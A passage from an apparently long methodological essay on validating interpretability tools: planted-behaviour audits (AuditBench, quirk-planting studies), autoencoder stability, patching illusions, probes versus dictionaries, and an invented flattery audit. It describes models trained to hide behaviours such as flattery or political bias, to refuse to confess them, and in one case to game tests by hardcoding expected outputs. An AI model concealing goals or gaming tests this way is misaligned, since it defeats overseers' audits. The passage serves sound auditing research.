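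The calculation assumes that the planted signals are independent, but twenty rewordings of one behaviour mostly test the same behaviour twenty times. The calculation also assumes that planted signals are as hard to find as real ones, and repeating the test cannot show whether they are.

### Behaviours planted in real models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, the largest set of planted behaviours for comparing auditing tools. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or opposing AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

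An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful additional tool used a second model to write many openings, which the examined model continued as plain text without the chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though in one group of models the agent detected opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them, up from 1 of 16.

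The results depended heavily on the training. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, whose behaviours came from documents. It succeeded in only 22.2% on the hardest group, whose behaviours came from conversations and whose anti-confession training penalised confessions directly. On that group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who tested only the easiest group would have recommended tools that barely help, or do harm, on the hardest.

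AuditBench also shows that a tool can reveal the right clue without helping the investigator. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The autoencoder pointed to entries about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A planted-signal control can measure whether the tool's output contains the evidence or whether an investigator reaches the right conclusion. These are separate target quantities, so researchers should specify which one they are measuring.

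Ten guesses also give an investigator ten chances to be right by luck. One way to measure this luck is to score the guesses about each model against the behaviours of the other models. There are 896 runs for each set of tools but only 14 behaviours, so even a tool that reliably found all 14 could miss up to 19% of other behaviours of the same kind.

### The same behaviour, planted differently

In AuditBench, some behaviours may have been easier to find because the models displayed them more strongly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues removed most of this difference in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). In two small models of about a billion parameters, they planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing military matters. They trained each quirk with seven methods, adjusting the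 training until the resulting models showed it about equally often. With a few exceptions, the rates were within six percentage points of a common reference. The main set contains 61 models.

The team then tried four tools, including *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. To find out how some of the tools would score by chance, they scored each quirk's results against the other two quirks.

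Even when the models behaved the same way, the tools' success varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of the methods differed from quirk to quirk. Quirks were often hardest to find when the team had built them into the model's original training (integrated training), as might happen with an accidental flaw, instead of adding them afterwards. Activation oracles averaged 41.1% accuracy over all the directly trained models and 10.8% over those with integrated training.

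Copying a quirk from one model to another made it even harder to find. The team trained 96 "student" models on replies written by "teacher" models that already had a quirk, and each student had a different base model from its teacher. Average accuracy fell to 16.3%, about two-fifths of the level for directly trained models. It was 5.6% for students whose teachers had been trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Copied quirks are possibly harder to find because the usual training data are unnatural in style and leave a trace that tools can detect, whereas a student learns from its teacher's ordinary replies.

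Minder and colleagues had found that mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed such traces, but here the effect was inconsistent. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing substantially lowered accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the differences between methods, though the team tested reordering for only one quirk.

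The quirks were harmless and the models small, so the exact figures may not carry over to a large model with a dangerous motive. It is probably still worth planting the same behaviour by several methods, including copying, and reporting how strongly each model shows it. Nobody knows which method best imitates a flaw that arises by accident, so the lowest detection rate across methods is a safer guide than the average.

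### What each result allows a researcher to claim

| Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| The tool gives the same result in the null case | The result is not evidence of whatever the researcher destroyed | The result is meaningless, or the tool is useless for every task |
| The result disappears in the null case | The result depends on what the researcher destroyed | The researcher's interpretation of it is correct |
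| The tool misses planted signals | Failure to find similar signals is weak evidence that they are absent | Anything the tool does find is false |
| The tool finds planted signals | It can find signals of that kind and strength, within the calculated miss rate | It would find signals that arose in another way |

The two error rates determine how much a finding should change the researcher's mind. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and that a tool detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm for 10% of the rest. It produces 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 16% of alarms are correct and each one needs checking by other means. A clean result is more useful, since it lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour from 2% to about 0.2%. But if the tool detects only 16% of hidden behaviours, roughly the rate for the copied quirks, a clean result lowers the chance only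 from 2% to 1.9%.

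## Testing a finding by other means and deciding what to change

Controls measure a tool's error rates over many cases, but a researcher with one finding wants to know whether that finding is true. To test it, they can repeat the analysis from other random starting points, change what the analysis found inside the model and observe how the model behaves, and answer the same question with a simple method that has a different objective.

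### Repeating the run

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random values set by a number called the *seed*. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries, on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the starting values. They counted an entry as reappearing in another run if some entry there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With ten times as much training, about 8% were still unstable.

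Stable entries account for most of the reconstruction. They were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. To offset this difference, the team silenced four unstable entries for every stable one, but silencing the unstable entries still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Unstable entries also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable entries.

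An unstable entry may still reflect real structure. In an artificial test, the team planted 80 features with directions of their own and 20 that all lay in one plane. Many different sets of entries can describe a plane equally well, and each run produced a different set. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, but the regions that different runs found for them were more alike than expected by chance. Unstable entries in the GPT-2 dictionaries also shared a region across runs. A researcher whose entry fails to reappear may therefore still be able to report the region, though the study does not prove that every unstable entry arises this way.

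Repeating an analysis is a good test for ties, where the objective allows several answers and chance picks one. It also passed a null control that interpretability scores had failed. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of results that stayed stable across runs fell sharply.

But a result that the objective strongly favours will be stable whether or not it answers the question. The clustering program would divide the consumer office's letters by language on every run. Likewise, if a dictionary is too small to include a rare deception feature, all ten runs will probably omit it. Stability also depends on the sparsity rule. With an L1 penalty, only 0.3% of entries were unstable, but the same penalty made crosscoders misclassify weak shared concepts as exclusive, and running more seeds would not remove that error.

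Averages over thousands of entries can hide exceptions, such as the unrepeatable top entries that Delisle and Tan found, so a researcher has to check the particular entry behind a finding. Few researchers can do 96 runs to check it. An entry that reappears in all five repeat runs could still have a 45% chance of failing to reappear in the next one, by the formula used for planted signals. If it reappears in all ten of ten runs, that chance could still be 26%.

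### Intervening, and the trap

If a model uses a feature, changing the feature should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on one input, copies part of its activations into a run on a second input, and checks whether the second output moves towards the first. The copied part can be a whole layer or a single direction.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a single direction can mislead. Their example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is

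0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher patches activations from a run on an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1. Copying the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. The researcher could instead patch along the direction halfway between the first and second units. The activations (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1) differ along this direction because of the first unit. Copying that difference adds 2 to each of the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This patch also produces the correct output, even though its direction excludes the third unit, the only one the network normally uses.

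A search that optimizes for the size of the effect on the output is likely to find such directions, because it doesn't require the model to use them. Makelov and colleagues ran such a search on GPT-2, using unfinished sentences. In one example, Mary and John go shopping and John hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They looked for a direction representing the order of the names, and measured how much patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means the preference typically reversed.

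| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden layer of one component | −8% | 0.0% |
| The best direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The best direction in the model's main stream of activations | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that later steps ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

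The direction in the hidden layer had a large effect, although replacing the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that cannot influence later computation. The direction in the main stream passed the same test.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion, since the network does respond in this way. They also show that the removal test rejects the right answer in the three-unit network, where patching the third unit without the ignored part gives 1.8 instead of 5. The objection is sound, but their calculation does not restore the rest of the direction to full length. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, and when both directions are restored to full length, both give 5. The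 test cannot separate good from bad directions here because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the output. GPT-2's layer has up to 768 such directions, so the test is more informative there.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed at most 4.2% of answers, compared with about 85% in their own study of another model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the same signal, so one of them can matter even if it can't change the answer by itself.

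The whole-layer result is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the length of a direction or on how "illusion" is defined. It could still mislead if the layer contained two opposite signals that normally cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues think unlikely. A researcher who has patched only a direction can claim that it can control the behaviour, but to claim that the model uses it, they should also patch the whole component, remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect later steps, and check that the patched activations stay within their normal range.

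### Simple methods aimed at the question

A dictionary describes everything in the activations, while a linear probe trained on labelled examples detects only the concept in question. If the probe detects that concept better than the dictionary does, the researcher has little reason to use the dictionary for it.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison for harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected dictionary entries to help with unfamiliar data, because a classifier built on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They therefore tested on data from new sources and included jailbreaks absent from the training data.

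The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. No single dictionary entry could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 entries fitted them but did clearly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of the prediction. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The dictionary also discarded relevant information. When a linear probe was given the original dictionary's reconstruction instead of the activations, it scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data but only 0.002 lower on familiar test data.

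*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test with 113 datasets. The researchers simulated a practitioner who picks whichever of five standard methods does best on validation data, and asked whether adding dictionary probes to the options improved results on new data. On average it didn't, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. Dictionary probes beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. When the probes could use every token of a text instead of just the last, they beat them 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% once the standard methods could use every token too, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from a weak baseline.

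An entry can miss the concept it seems to represent. An entry for "living room" detected the phrase in English almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, but it scored only 0.64 on French translations and did not activate on the French phrase at all.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different methods detect each of 500 concepts in a text and how well they steer a model to include the concept in a reply. Steering is scored from 0 to 2, and to score well a reply must also be fluent and follow the user's instruction.

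| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Dictionary entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Dictionary entry chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

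The dictionaries did badly on both tasks, although the concepts came from their own published descriptions. Choosing entries with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the gap in detection came from poor descriptions rather than missing concepts. The word-count baseline scored 0.914 without using a model's activations, so a high detection score on these texts is weak evidence about what a model represents.

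### Known and unknown concepts

Later work improved the dictionaries' steering results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched dictionary entries to the tags that users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, steering with these entries scored close to the *AxBench* result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. Steering with the entries still scored below prompting overall, but the gap mostly closed when the researchers scored only whether the concept appeared.

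This shows that some entries steer well and that bad descriptions had hidden them. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts with a good match, so a dictionary may still lack a good entry for a concept the researcher chose beforehand. They also required at least 50 posts per tag, which may have favoured the common topics that reconstruction rewards.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends dictionaries on different grounds. It accepts the negative results from probing and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept and a method designed for that concept will often do better. But it denies that these results apply to discovery, where the method has to find the concept, as in auditing a model for unknown biases.

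A dictionary helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. An entry that seemed to respond to question marks separated their harmful requests from the harmless ones, and they realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training any of the final probes, so the linear probe's near-perfect score is partly due to the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw: AI-written texts ended in a full stop more often than human ones. They then showed that an ordinary classifier could reveal it, by running the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it responded most to punctuation. This check works if somebody thinks to run it, but the classifier mixes several signals into one, while a dictionary can separate them.

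The case for discovery is plausible, but it needs its own comparisons. In AuditBench's search for hidden behaviours, dictionaries helped little overall.

### Repair the objective or judge by tasks?

Researchers disagree about what to do next. Some want to repair the objectives, and one method has worked. It is to identify a defect, show how the loss produces it, change the loss and check that the defect has gone. Smith and colleagues did this for entries that activate on more than about 10% of tokens and are often hard to interpret. The usual penalty counts active entries, so it depends only on the entries' average frequency. Two entries active on 1% and 39% of tokens get the same penalty as two active on 20% each. Adding the squared frequencies distinguishes the two pairs, since 0.01² + 0.39² = 0.152 and 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.080. The change removed most of the overactive entries and made reconstruction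 slightly worse. Redesigning crosscoder losses and setting aside the first component are repairs of the same kind.

However, repairs address only the defects someone has noticed, and they may not help answer the researcher's question. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024, the newer ones were slightly better for probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks researchers care about.

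Some researchers would judge tools by practical tasks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how its interpretability team moved away from the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now measures progress on "proxy tasks", which stand in for a safety goal. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. The best argument for this approach is that tasks can prove researchers wrong. The Google DeepMind team made a clear prediction about unfamiliar data that turned out to be false, and better reconstruction would not have revealed the error.

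Critics reply that a task score is one more substitute for the real question. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* urges researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. The results in *AxBench* lend some support to this objection. The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection and among the worst for steering, so whether probes "work" depends on the task chosen. A perfect score for detecting harmful requests also doesn't show whether the model has a concept of harmful intent or the probe combines many other concepts. Smith and colleagues say they are no longer sure that even an ideal dictionary should have won their comparison, and Kantamneni and colleagues call probing a proxy too.

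Much of this dispute doesn't matter to a researcher with a single finding, because the quantity they want to know determines the right test. If the question is about behaviour, the researcher can often measure that behaviour directly, and the "task" is then the behaviour itself rather than a proxy for it. If the question is about what the model computes, the researcher needs interventions, because a classification score cannot answer it. The critics' objection is strongest when a whole field is choosing which tools to develop, since nobody can list all the questions people will use those tools to answer. Even then, a task that can contradict a prediction provides better evidence than a falling loss.

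### An invented audit

The following audit and all its numbers are invented. A company has fine-tuned a chat model on conversations from its writing service and asks, "Did fine-tuning make this model flatter users more?"

The audit team first defines a flattering reply as one that rates the user's work or opinion more highly than independent readers do. It wants to measure the share of flattering replies from the new model minus the share from the old one. Both models answer the same prompts with the same settings. The prompts are a random sample from last month's conversations, half about users' own writing and half about their opinions. The company would not act on a change of less than 1 percentage point.

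Before seeing any results, the team adopts a rule:

- Change the tool if its objective favours something other than flattery, or if its error rates for the two models differ by more than 1 point.
- Narrow the claim if the 95% interval excludes zero for one of the two kinds of prompt but not for the other.
- Drop the claim if the evidence for it is no stronger than in a null control.

Someone suggests training an autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations and reading the top entries. The team estimates which entries the training objective would favour. Fine-tuning has made the model's tone warmer, a shift of size 1 on 20% of tokens, so an entry for warmth scores 0.20 × 1² = 0.2. A shift of size 2 towards praising the user, on 0.5% of tokens, would score 0.005 × 2² = 0.02. Warmth would score ten times higher than praise, so it would rank above praise whether or not flattery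 had increased. The team keeps the autoencoder as a source of leads and looks for another tool to answer the question.

A language model then judges 4,000 replies from each model and labels 12% of the old model's replies and 18% of the new one's as flattering. Readers check a sample without knowing which model wrote each reply. They find that the judge catches 90% of the flattery from both models but wrongly flags 4% of the old model's other replies and 8% of the new one's, apparently because it counts warmth as flattery. The 4-point gap in wrong flags is over the limit, so the team changes the tool again and has the readers label all 8,000 replies.

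By the readers' labels, flattery rose from 9.3% to 12.2%, an increase of 2.9 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.3). About half of the 6-point increase measured by the judge came from the judge's errors. In a null control, a second set of replies from the old model scored 9.0%, 0.3 points from the first set. In a planted-signal control, the readers detected 4.6 of the 5 points added.

For users' own writing, flattery rose from 10.0% to 15.0%, an increase of 5.0 points with an interval of 3.0 to 7.0. For opinions, it rose from 8.6% to 9.4%, an increase of 0.8 points with an interval of −1.0 to 2.6. Because the second interval includes zero, the team narrows the claim to writing.

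The autoencoder contained an entry for praising the user, and it reappeared in nine of ten repeat runs. If this entry causes the increase, deleting it from the new model should lower the rate of flattery about writing from 15.0% to around 10%. Deleting it lowers the rate to 14.6%, and deleting a random, equally active entry lowers it to 14.7%. The team drops the claim that the entry explains the flattery, but does not report that it has no effect, because the data are compatible with a reduction of up to 2.6 points.

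The company receives this answer: "Fine-tuning raised the share of replies that flatter users about their own writing from 10.0% to 15.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 7.0 points for the increase. We found no clear change in flattery about users' opinions, where the interval is −1.0 to 2.6 points. The figures apply to prompts like last month's. We do not know what inside the model causes the increase."
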